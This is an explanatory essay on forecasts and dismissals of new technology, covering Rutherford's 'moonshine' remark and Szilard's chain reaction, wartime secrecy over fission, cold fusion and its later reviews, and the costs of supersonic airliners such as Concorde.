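Contemporary reports differ on how strongly Rutherford dismissed atomic energy. The Times of 12 September, reprinted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reports that he called transmuting atoms "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), calls hopes of obtaining energy this way "the merest moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a more careful version, in which Rutherford limited the claim to present knowledge and "the means at present at our disposal". That limit had disappeared by the time the news reached New Zealand, where a cable in the Evening Star, *MARSH OF SCIENCE* (1933), reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

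With that qualification, the statement was only about the means available at the time, and it was correct. But Rutherford sometimes went further. His biographer A. S. Eve quotes him as saying that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

His reasons came from his own laboratory. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton used a high voltage to fire protons (hydrogen nuclei) at lithium. When a proton entered a lithium nucleus, the nucleus split into two helium nuclei and released about 17 million electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt). *LORD RUTHERFORD’S WORK*, a newspaper report from that August, said the split released a hundred times the energy of the particle that caused it.

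However, nearly every proton missed. A nucleus is a tiny target, and its positive charge repels the positively charged proton. In 1936 Rutherford put the success rate at one proton in 100 million. If *p* is the chance of a hit, *Q* the energy released by a hit and *E* the energy given to each proton, then

energy returned for each unit spent = *pQ*/*E*.

With protons of one million electronvolts, this comes to 17/100,000,000. The machine used about six million times as much energy as it released.

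Many physicists agreed with Rutherford, including I. I. Rabi of Columbia University, who supported him in the press. Albert Einstein compared splitting atoms by bombardment to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of releasing atomic energy seemed. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California, disagreed and called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". But better aim alone would have had to improve the result by a factor of millions.

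### Whether he believed it

According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon.

Rutherford had considered atomic weapons. In August 1914 a New Zealand reporter interviewed him about the atomic bombs in H. G. Wells's new novel *The World Set Free* (*RADIO ACTIVITY*). Two years later he told a public meeting he hoped nobody would release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he suggested to Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence.

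Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether the remark to Hankey was idle talk, and they report other evidence against Jenkin's theory. Rutherford privately assured an old friend that if dangerous atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago on a planet as old as Earth, and that he slept soundly. In a public lecture in January 1936, he said slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could find a cheap way to produce them. He is unlikely to have said this in public if he was trying to conceal the route to a weapon. Rutherford probably meant what he said about protons and kept an open mind about neutrons.

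### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. He recalls in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) that he thought it over as he walked, and stopped at a red light on Southampton Row. As he crossed, he realised that there might be an element whose nuclei released two neutrons whenever they absorbed one. A large enough lump of it could keep a reaction going by itself.

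Szilard also proposed a different scheme to Rutherford, in which helium nuclei would knock out protons and the protons would split lithium into more helium nuclei. Every particle in this chain carried a charge, so nearly all of them would miss their targets and the reaction would die out at once. Szilard told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office.

The neutron version avoids Rutherford's objection. A neutron has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. Inside a large block, it moves around until a nucleus absorbs it or it escapes, so it does not need to be aimed. Making neutrons still takes too much energy, the difficulty Rutherford mentioned in 1936. But if each split releases new neutrons, the reaction makes its own, and the experimenter has to supply only the first few.

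The outcome then depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each split that cause another. One initial split leads to *k*ⁿ splits in the *n*th round.

| *k* | Splits in round 10 | Splits in round 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | about 2,000 |
| 2 | 1,024 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. A reactor holds *k* at 1 to produce steady power, and a bomb needs *k* well above 1. At *k* = 2, the total number of splits after 80 rounds is roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium, so the energy used to supply the first neutron hardly matters.

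Size matters because neutrons form throughout the block's volume but escape only through its surface, so a larger block loses a smaller share of them. Simon Newcomb used the same scaling law to argue against the aeroplane, but here it favours the larger device. The smallest amount of material that can sustain the reaction is the critical mass.

### The search for an element

Szilard began filing patent applications in March 1934. He had read Wells's novel and wanted to keep the chain reaction secret, so he assigned the patent covering it to the British Admiralty, which could seal it. He had not yet found an element that would sustain a chain reaction. His main candidate, beryllium, looked unstable only because of an error in the published mass of helium.

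Leo Szilard wanted to pay someone to test all 92 known elements, which he thought would cost £2,000. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. The refusals may have been fortunate, since a successful search in the mid-1930s would have given every government, including Germany's, several more years to build a bomb before the war.

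By late 1938 Szilard had given up too. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two and releasing about 200 million electronvolts. They called the process fission. Szilard heard the news in January and cabled London to keep the patent.

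Atomic energy did need a great discovery, as Newcomb had wrongly thought flight did. Badash and colleagues found that even the optimists had expected to improve known processes, and that nobody had predicted fission. Rutherford, who died in 1937, before fission was discovered, had been right about the reactions he knew. He went wrong when he stopped limiting his claim to present knowledge and treated those reactions as the only ones possible.

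### Fermi, Rabi and ten per cent

Fission would sustain a chain reaction only if it released enough neutrons. If it did, Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists to keep the result from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, had just arrived at Columbia from Fascist Italy. Szilard asked Rabi to speak to him, and Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!"

Szilard recalls that he and Rabi then went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying from pneumonia.

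The story depends on what Szilard remembered about twenty years later, but the dispute over secrecy that followed is well documented. Rabi objected to the word "remote", not to Fermi's estimate, because whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on what would be lost. Fermi's ten per cent was the chance of a chain reaction. A bomb that killed people required several further uncertain steps, so the chance of dying was lower, though still far too high to ignore.

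The exchange also shows that a dismissal can sound more confident than the estimate behind it. A forecaster who says "Nuts!" to something but gives it a ten per cent chance expects such dismissals to be wrong about one time in ten.

People worried about AI now cite the story of Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi. One example is *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the danger of human extinction from AI. The piece warns against concluding that every remote possibility comes true, and says that Fermi reconsidered. In Szilard's account, however, Fermi continued to play down the danger.

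A cheap experiment settled whether fission releases neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor, rented a gram of radium and got Columbia's permission to work there for three months. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi also detected them, by another method. The US Army had turned down a similarly cheap test in 1905, when the Wrights offered to prove that they could fly.

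### Keeping the results secret

Szilard had been proposing secrecy since 1935, when he predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard's plan in 1939 was that scientists would still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority. Blackett and Cockcroft offered support in Britain, and the editor of the leading American physics journal co-operated.

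Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to keep its results secret. Szilard had written to Joliot on 2 February, but Fermi wrote two days later without mentioning secrecy, and the French doubted that every competitor would keep quiet. They also needed published results to raise money. In March they reported that fission released neutrons. The Columbia physicists published their own results on 15 April, and a week later the French reported that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons on average (the correct figure is about 2.5).

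This second French paper quickly prompted action in Germany and Britain. On 24 April, two German chemists wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive, and on 29 April a government conference decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. British physicists also alerted their government. Secrecy could have delayed these steps, but probably not for long, because German scientists had discovered fission and other laboratories could count the neutrons themselves.

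A second attempt at secrecy worked better. In 1940 Fermi's measurements showed that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many. Szilard asked him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of his department agreed with Szilard. German physicists, relying on their own measurements, judged graphite unsuitable and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. By Weart's count, physicists withheld two other findings crucial to the bomb: that reactors could make plutonium, and that it was feasible to separate enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 for an explosive.

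Secrecy had drawbacks too. In 1940 the chairman of the US government's uranium committee wanted to keep Szilard and Fermi out of a meeting about their own work because the subject was secret. Later, TIME reported that so little research remained open that *The Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

### Warning governments

Fermi cautiously briefed the US Navy in March 1939, and the Navy did little in response. That summer Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, all refugees from Hungary, turned to Einstein, who signed a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August. It warned that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a port. An adviser delivered it on 11 October, and Roosevelt set up the uranium committee.

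At the first meeting of the Advisory Committee on Uranium, an Army colonel told the physicists that morale, not weapons, won wars. Wigner replied that perhaps the Army's budget could then be cut. The colonel promised them $6,000, which arrived in the spring of 1940. Szilard recalls that for most of a year nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium.

Officials also worried about looking foolish. When the physicists discussed spending about half a million dollars, the chairman said he would dissolve their advisory group, because Congress might investigate if they spent the money on a reaction that proved impossible. Congressmen had already mocked the War Department for funding Samuel Langley's flying machine. An official could expect blame for wasting money on a false alarm, but probably not for missing a danger that nearly everyone else had missed.

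Many physicists still doubted that a bomb was practical. Bohr argued in April 1939 that separating enough uranium-235 would take a country's entire effort. In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb needed only a few kilograms of uranium-235, not tons. *Fermi and Szilard* dates the joint American and British project to late 1941, after Mark Oliphant brought Frisch and Peierls's memorandum to American physicists. Einstein's letter helped start the effort, but the British calculation probably did more to persuade people that a bomb was feasible.

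Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Szilard shook Fermi's hand and said the day would go down as "a black day in the history of mankind", according to an interview published by the American Institute of Physics. In August 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki, killing more than 100,000 people. The project had cost $2 billion, so Bohr was nearly right about the effort a bomb would take.

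The physicists had acted mainly because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without one. The physicists could not have known this in 1939, and waiting for proof might have been fatal. But their precaution also led the United States to build the weapon they feared, which it then used against Japan.

### Electricity too cheap to meter

The most famous postwar error about atomic energy was an overly optimistic prediction. On 16 September 1954, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers at a dinner that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same speech he predicted much longer lives and an end to great famines.

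Defenders of nuclear power have argued that Strauss meant fusion, the joining of light nuclei, on which the commission had a secret programme. In *Too Cheap to Meter*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the historian Thomas Wellock found no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he repeated the prediction. He was much more cautious about fusion, which he called a very long-range prospect in 1955.

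Electricity companies rejected the promise at the time. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth" because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if uranium were free, someone would have to pay for the power station and the lines to each house. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called the idea a "delusion". Like the best forecasters of the telephone, the companies knew their costs, and they were right. Nuclear stations now supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, and customers still pay for it by the unit.

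Fifteen years earlier, on 25 January 1939, Szilard had told Strauss about fission. He said that it might make atomic bombs possible, but that he did not expect nuclear power to be worth its cost.

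## Cold fusion, a dismissal that held

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a flask on a table. They seemed to have found a way to provide the electricity "too cheap to meter" that Lewis Strauss had promised 35 years earlier. Most physicists rejected the claim within weeks, and 37 years of further experiments have not overturned their verdict.

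Fleischmann and Pons placed a palladium electrode and a platinum one in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. An electric current split the water, and the deuterium soaked into the palladium. They said their cells gave off more heat than the current and any chemical reaction could explain. Fusion releases millions of times as much energy as a chemical reaction, so they concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

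Fleischmann was a distinguished electrochemist, and people took him seriously. According to an essay by the Caltech physicist David Goodstein in Engineering & Science (1994), Fleischmann and Pons went to the press because they feared that Steven Jones, at nearby Brigham Young University, would publish first. Jones claimed only a small number of neutrons and no heat.

### Why the nuclei should not fuse

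The US Department of Energy asked a panel of scientists to investigate. Their report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), begins with the repulsion between deuterium nuclei, which are all positively charged. To fuse, two nuclei must come within about a hundred-thousandth of a nanometre of each other, some 10,000 times closer than atoms normally sit. In the sun, temperatures of millions of degrees drive them together. At room temperature they can fuse only by tunnelling, a quantum effect that occasionally lets a particle cross a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. In a mass of deuterium gas as heavy as the sun, tunnelling would cause about one fusion a year. The Utah results required a rate at least 10⁴⁰ times higher.

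Deuterium nuclei are at least 0.17 nanometres apart in palladium, compared with 0.074 in a molecule of deuterium gas. Supporters of cold fusion had hoped that the metal packed them closer together.

This argument would have been risky by itself. Rutherford had been right about every nuclear reaction he knew, and then chemists discovered fission. Physicists also knew that one kind of fusion works without great heat. A muon, a particle like an electron but 207 times as heavy, can bind two deuterium nuclei closely enough for them to fuse, although making muons takes more energy than the fusions return. Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) reports that research on such exotic atoms is thriving but does not offer an answer to the energy crisis. Since fusion at room temperature was possible in principle, the critics needed evidence about the Utah cells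 themselves.

### The missing neutrons

Fusion leaves products that are much easier to detect than heat. In every experiment physicists had done, deuterium nuclei fused in three ways, in nearly fixed proportions.

| Products | Energy released (MeV) | Share of fusions |
|---|---|---|
| Helium-3 and a neutron | 3.27 | about half |
| Tritium and a proton | 4.03 | about half |
| Helium-4 and a gamma ray | 23.85 | about one in 10 million |

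One watt is one joule a second, or 6.24 × 10¹² million electronvolts (MeV) a second. The two common reactions release 3.65 MeV on average, so a cell producing one watt from fusion needs

6.24 × 10¹² / 3.65 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² fusions a second.

About half of deuterium fusions release a neutron, so producing one watt of heat this way would release roughly 850 billion neutrons a second. Without shielding, that would probably give anyone working beside the cell a fatal dose of radiation within hours. Fleischmann and Pons reported about a billionth of the neutrons that their heat implied.

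Supporters replied that fusion might proceed differently inside a metal. If every fusion produced tritium and a proton, one watt would still produce at least 30 million neutrons a second, because the fast tritium nuclei would strike other deuterium and release one neutron for every 10,000 to 50,000 tritium nuclei. If every fusion produced helium-4, one watt would produce 260 billion gamma rays a second. Some theorists suggested that the metal absorbed this energy as vibration, so no gamma rays escaped. But the helium would remain, and laboratories that had examined used electrodes by late 1989 had reported none. Fleischmann and Pons's claim therefore required two unknown effects, one to bring the nuclei together and another to change what happened when they fused.

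### How a cell can seem to make heat

Measuring heat in these cells, or calorimetry, is difficult. In an open cell, the deuterium and oxygen escape as gas, carrying away energy at a rate equal to 1.53 volts times the current. Experimenters add this amount to the heat they measure. If some of the gas recombines into water inside the cell, they count its energy twice.

For example, a cell that draws one amp at 5 volts takes in 5 watts. It should give off 3.47 watts as heat and 1.53 watts as chemical energy in the gas. If a fifth of the gas recombines in the cell, the measured heat rises to 3.78 watts. A researcher who assumes that no gas recombined still adds 1.53 watts and gets 5.31, an apparent excess of 6%.

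Most groups that found extra heat put it between 5% and 30%. Recombination could not explain the highest figure from Utah, 111%, and the panel admitted it did not understand the sudden bursts of heat that some laboratories saw. But most experimenters who used closed cells, which deliberately recombine all the gas, found no extra heat.

The Caltech chemist Nathan Lewis raised other problems. Hot spots in the liquid could distort the temperature readings, and the cell might store chemical energy and release it later. Fleischmann and Pons had also not reported running the same cell with ordinary water, the obvious comparison.

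### The laboratories that tried it

Laboratories around the world began trying to repeat the experiment within hours of the announcement. Lewis's group ran five cells, used ordinary water as a control, and found no excess heat, neutrons, tritium or helium. Lewis and the theorist Steven Koonin presented the case against cold fusion to the American Physical Society in Baltimore on 1 May, less than six weeks after the press conference. Goodstein thought this session ended the matter for mainstream science.

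Others ran longer tests. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found nothing in more than 200 hours. Britain's Harwell laboratory ran 11 cells for up to 33 days, along with 14 controls. Laboratory summaries submitted to the Department of Energy (1989) show that Sandia National Laboratories ran cells for up to 45 days without finding heat, tritium or neutrons. Sandia's detectors did produce false positives, including bursts of neutrons, which a laboratory could easily have announced as a confirmation.

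The panel counted five groups with excess heat and 13 without in the published papers and manuscripts it received. Among unpublished reports, 11 groups had seen heat or bursts in some cells and 13 had not. These counts can't settle whether the effect was real, because a faulty calorimeter can produce a false positive and a badly prepared electrode a false negative. Stronger evidence against the effect is that when groups with positive results sent their cells or materials to other laboratories, those laboratories usually failed to find the heat. Panel members visited several sites and never saw a cell that its owners said was producing excess heat at the time.

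Critics of cold fusion built the cells and ran them for weeks, whereas Newcomb had dismissed flying machines without testing any and the US Army had refused even to watch the Wrights fly. Fleischmann and Pons's claim also implied specific, measurable results, and the fusion products did not appear in the necessary amounts.

The official verdict was milder than the physicists' reputation for scorn suggests. The Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research* reported that a July draft found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source. The final report in November opposed special funding but supported modest, carefully focused experiments. Norman Ramsey, a co-chairman who had just won a Nobel Prize, threatened to resign unless the report included a preamble saying that nobody could yet categorically prove or disprove all the claims. The preamble explained that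 supporters agreed the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so they could discount any experiment that failed to find it.

### The 2004 review

Researchers who had stayed in the field persuaded the government to look again. For the Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004), 18 reviewers examined the best evidence supporters could assemble. They split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power. Two-thirds of those who commented on the evidence for nuclear reactions found it inconclusive, one found it convincing and the rest were somewhat convinced.

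Supporters now reported finding helium, but only in five of 16 cells that reportedly produced heat, and at levels close to the background. Some reviewers suspected the helium had leaked in from the air. Most reviewers, including some who believed in the heat, said experimenters could not repeat the effect reliably and it had grown no larger in over a decade. The review reached conclusions similar to those of 1989. Nearly all the reviewers favoured funding good individual proposals, and none recommended a dedicated federal programme.

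The US Navy had the same trouble with reproducibility. *Low energy nuclear reaction research at the naval research laboratory* (2013), a summary of about eight years' work, reports occasional large bursts of unexplained energy in electrochemical cells, but with a success rate below 6%, too low for the researchers to discover what triggered the bursts.

### Google's programme and the experiments since

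Google began funding a new investigation in 2015, with about 30 researchers on some 12 projects, and kept it confidential until 2019. The researchers reported in *Nature* that they had found no excess heat or other effect that lacked an ordinary explanation. Physics World's *'Cold case' of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) reports that they still thought the earlier dismissal might have been "premature", because nobody had properly created the conditions in which supporters expect the effect, particularly palladium packed very full of deuterium. In Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?*, the team's leader, Curtis Berlinguette, explains that such palladium is too unstable for reliable measurements.

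Berlinguette's group published a positive result in *Nature* in August 2025, but for a different process. The University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) describes a bench-top particle accelerator that fires deuterium at a palladium target. Nobody doubts that this causes some fusion. The group used an electrochemical cell to push more deuterium into the back of the target, and the fusion rate rose by 15% on average.

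The experiment produced no excess heat. According to Nature Asia, the reactor gave out about a billionth of a watt of fusion power for 15 watts of input. That is too little heat for any calorimeter to pick out, but by the calculation above it corresponds to some 850 neutrons a second, which a detector can count. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, the science writer Philip Ball thinks the team was right in its more modest hope that studying hydrogen inside palladium would lead to new science even if cold fusion proved impossible. The result does not vindicate Fleischmann and Pons, because their cells had no accelerator.

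Two publications from 2026 also support the idea that metals can alter fusion rates, but neither shows a cell producing more energy than it uses. *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* (Feldman, 2026) describes an experiment suggesting that the environment inside a metal affects how readily deuterium fuses. A technology notice from Berkeley Lab (2026) describes a method that uses radioactive material to trigger fusion in deuterium-loaded metal. The reaction emits protons and neutrons at the usual energies, the products that were missing in Utah.

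Claims of excess heat have also continued. Ventura (2026), in *Cold Fusion & LENR*, reports that the French physicist Jean-Paul Biberian measured 10 watts of excess heat from 10 grams of metal powder in his home laboratory. The claim comes from an interview on an enthusiasts' website and carries little weight until other laboratories repeat the experiment.

### Did ridicule close the field too early?

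*Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the defenders' complaint. Two of the three work on a government-funded project in the field, and they acknowledge that they are not detached. They argue that the reviewers asked whether there was convincing evidence for cold fusion, but should have asked whether there was convincing evidence against it, because the potential benefit was so large.

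They also object to the mockery. In March 1990 David Lindley, an editor at *Nature*, wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery, even a little unqualified vituperation" would have finished cold fusion sooner. He praised great scientists for their confidence in dismissing ideas, and cited Rutherford's "moonshine", a poor example because Rutherford had been wrong about nuclear energy. Contempt also had practical effects. In Rome in 1993, Goodstein watched a respected Italian physicist present new results to colleagues who listened politely but took none of it in.

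Their most technical complaint is that the failed replications were not true replications, because Fleischmann and Pons never published a full procedure. The two chemists reportedly saw heat in only 10% to 20% of their electrodes, and MIT tested only one. A single test would miss such an effect at least 80% of the time. But six of the 13 groups that published negative results ran about 50 cells between them. If each cell had a 10% chance of working, all 50 would fail about once in 200 attempts. With a 20% chance, they would all fail about once in 70,000.

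Defenders can answer that the critics prepared their palladium badly, so their cells could not have worked. By 1993 supporters were reporting that heat appeared only when the metal held more than 0.85 deuterium atoms for each palladium atom. This reasonable hypothesis is the best argument for the later experiments. But Sandia had exceeded that ratio in 1989, using other ways of loading the metal, and detected no charged particles. Supporters have also had more than thirty years to use the threshold to develop a procedure that works in any laboratory. In 2021 the US energy research agency ARPA-E, which was sympathetic enough to consider funding the field, said that no widely accepted, repeatable experiment existed.

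The complaint that critics were scornful is fair, and the scorn probably kept some good researchers away, but the research continued. Utah opened a National Cold Fusion Institute in August 1989, which closed in 1991, and a Toyota subsidiary built Fleischmann and Pons a laboratory in France. Several governments and companies also kept funding the work.

### What the second looks cost

Most of the later figures below come from Messinger and colleagues. The estimate for Google is from *Google funds cold fusion research*, and Goodstein reported the Japanese commitment.

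| Source of money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US experiments, all funders | 1989 | several tens of millions of dollars |
| Japanese trade ministry | four years from about 1993 | $30 million |
| Private gift to the University of Missouri | 2012 | $5.5 million |
| Google | 2015–2019 | about $10 million |
| European Union, two projects | 2020–2024 | €9.7 million |
| ARPA-E, eight projects | from 2022 | about $10 million |
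| Tokyo government, to the company Clean Planet | 2025 | $6.8 million |

The spending in the table totals a little over $100 million, roughly $43 million of it since 2012. The table leaves out the Navy's work and most private investment, so the true total is higher. By comparison, the Google-funded researchers put the cost of ITER, the international hot-fusion reactor, at $25 billion.

The prize would have been enormous. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Technology Forecast* (2009) judged with high confidence that room-temperature nuclear energy would be a disruptive technology if it worked. Suppose, as a round figure, that it would be worth $1 trillion, and that $43 million of research had a one-in-ten chance of establishing the effect if it was real. The research would then be worth its cost if the chance that cold fusion was real exceeded

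$43 million / (0.1 × $1 trillion) = 0.043%, or about one in 2,300.

A physicist could think cold fusion was very probably false and still approve that budget. The 1989 panel and the 2004 reviewers came close to this position when they rejected large programmes but supported small, well-designed experiments.

The same calculation would support almost any invention whose promoter promised a trillion dollars, so the estimated probability of success needs evidence behind it. Cold fusion had a better claim than most because competent laboratories had reported heat they could not explain. Each careful experiment that has since failed to find the effect has lowered the odds, and a budget that made sense in 2015 may not make sense now. The kind of experiment also matters. Several of the 2004 reviewers thought that more work like that of the previous fifteen years would teach physicists little, so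 ARPA-E gave priority to detecting radiation over measuring heat.

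## The supersonic airliner, a dismissal on cost

Critics of the supersonic airliner accepted that it would fly but argued that it would burn too much fuel, make too much noise and cost too much for most travellers. Physicists, by contrast, rejected cold fusion because they doubted that the effect existed. The airliner's critics were largely right about Concorde, the Anglo-French aircraft that carried passengers from 1976 to 2003.

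### What governments and manufacturers expected

In June 1963, soon after Pan American World Airways took options on six Concordes, President Kennedy committed the US government to building a larger and faster aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran the programme and chose Boeing's design. In a fact sheet quoted in American Heritage's *here comes superplane*, the FAA projected sales of 500 American aircraft by 1990 at about $40 million each, or $20 billion in total. PBS reports that Concorde's early successes led to projections of a fleet of 250. AirlineRatings reports that 26 airlines took 122 delivery positions for Boeing's aircraft, which did not oblige them to buy.

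In a leaflet, AIA, the American aerospace manufacturers' trade association, said the supersonic airliner would help keep air travel "within the means of the average American". AIA multiplied seats by speed and concluded that the aircraft would be twice as productive as a jumbo jet. This calculation left out time on the ground. Suppose a jumbo jet crosses the Atlantic in seven hours, a supersonic airliner does it in three, and each then needs two hours to unload, refuel and load. The supersonic airliner makes 1.8 crossings for each one by the jumbo. With 300 seats against about 400, it carries only about a third more people in the same time.

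Officials had heard doubts from the start. *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) reports that Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had found "no economic justification" for the programme. The government went ahead mainly because it feared losing the market and national prestige to Europe or the Soviet Union.

### The critics' case

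The first prominent critic was Bo Lundberg, a Swedish aeronautical expert. He concentrated on the sonic boom, the explosive noise people hear when an aircraft's shock wave reaches them. The boom follows the aircraft for the whole supersonic part of its flight, over a strip tens of miles wide. Suisman's *The Great Boomdoggle* credits Lundberg with leading the opposition until 1966. The physicist William Shurcliff then took over with his Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which he ran from home in the evenings.

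The government's own test supported the critics. In 1964 the FAA exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 filed claims for broken glass and plaster. At the end, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, but about a quarter did not. Kennedy's 1963 proposal had called for an aircraft weighing 350,000 pounds, but Boeing's design grew to 750,000. An official told the *New York Times*, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The test booms averaged 1.3 pounds of extra pressure per square foot, and engineers expected Boeing's aircraft to produce 2 when cruising and 3.5 when accelerating.

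President Nixon commissioned two reviews in 1969. A panel under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending the contracts, and the administration kept the panel's report secret. The other reviewers doubted that the aircraft could compete with ordinary jets and expected most people to find its sonic boom intolerable. Nixon continued the programme anyway.

Garwin then testified to Congress that one of the aircraft would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. His arithmetic was right, because the difference was 17 decibels, which is about 50 times the sound energy. But people hear a 10-decibel rise as roughly a doubling of loudness, so one take-off would have sounded about three times as loud as a jumbo's.

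Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked at the Department of Transportation, calculated that the aircraft would burn 0.33 pounds of fuel per seat-mile, about twice as much as a Boeing 747. He added that 500 of them would use almost as much fuel as all the motor vehicles in the United States combined. For that total, he assumed that each aircraft would make three transatlantic round trips a day, which would leave about an hour on the ground between flights. He probably overstated the total, but the figure per seat-mile did not depend on that assumption.

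Moss's Coalition Against the SST (supersonic transport) also persuaded fifteen economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, to explain publicly why they opposed the programme. Russell Train, who chaired the government's environmental council, warned that exhaust from a large fleet might damage the ozone layer, but no large fleet ever flew, so his warning was never tested.

### Congress refuses the money

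The House of Representatives approved the airliner's 1970 funding by four votes, but the Senate rejected it that December by 52 to 41. Nixon then asked for another $290 million for two prototypes. In March 1971 the House voted to stop the funding, by 218 to 204 according to The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204*, or 215 to 204 according to MiGFlug's *The Boeing 2707*. MiGFlug gives the Senate vote that followed as 51 to 46. Supporters tried again in May, but the Senate removed their $85.3 million by 58 to 37 (Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*). The government had spent nearly $1 billion on the project.

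Primack and von Hippel conclude that the environmental objections attracted public attention, but that Congress withdrew support mainly because it had better uses for the money. Boeing never completed a prototype, so the critics' forecasts about that aircraft were never tested, and the closest available test is Concorde.

### Concorde and the 747 on the same route

In the frequent flyers' forum post *Concorde fuel consumption*, LondonElite (2003) repeats another member's approximate fuel figures for London to New York. The seat numbers below are round figures for typical cabins.

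| London to New York | Concorde | Boeing 747-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned | 80,000 kg | 65,000 kg |
| Seats | 100 | 400 |
| Fuel per seat | 800 kg | 163 kg |

Concorde burned about 4.9 times as much fuel per seat, according to a forum post. That is a weak source, but a PBS classroom handout, *Supersonic Dream*, also shows Concorde using much more fuel. Its figures work out at about 430 kg per person for Concorde and 160 kg for the older 747-100, a ratio of 2.8. That ratio is probably too low, because the calculation assumes Concorde flew at close to cruising speed from take-off to landing.

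The extra 637 kg of fuel is about 210 US gallons. American airlines paid roughly 12 cents a gallon before the oil crisis of 1973, so the extra fuel would have cost about $25 a seat each way. By 1981 they paid about $1 a gallon, which raised that cost to about $210. The critics had identified the right weakness, but nobody in Congress in 1971 knew how much fuel prices were about to rise.

### Why the gap is hard to close

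In level flight the wings' lift equals the aircraft's weight and the engines' thrust equals the drag, so

thrust needed = weight / lift-to-drag ratio.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere* (1999) gives a lift-to-drag ratio of about 20 for subsonic airliners and no more than about 9 for supersonic ones. A supersonic aircraft loses energy to its shock waves, and designers can reduce that loss but cannot eliminate it. Each tonne of supersonic aircraft therefore needs about 2.2 times (20/9) as much thrust as a tonne of subsonic aircraft. It also needs about 2.2 times as much fuel per mile, because the two kinds of engine are about equally efficient at cruising speed.

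Concorde also weighed more per passenger, partly because it carried so much fuel. By PBS's figures, its take-off mass was 1.7 tonnes per person aboard, compared with 0.8 for the 747-100, a ratio of 2.1. Multiplying 2.2 by 2.1 gives 4.6, close to the 4.9 from the forum's figures.

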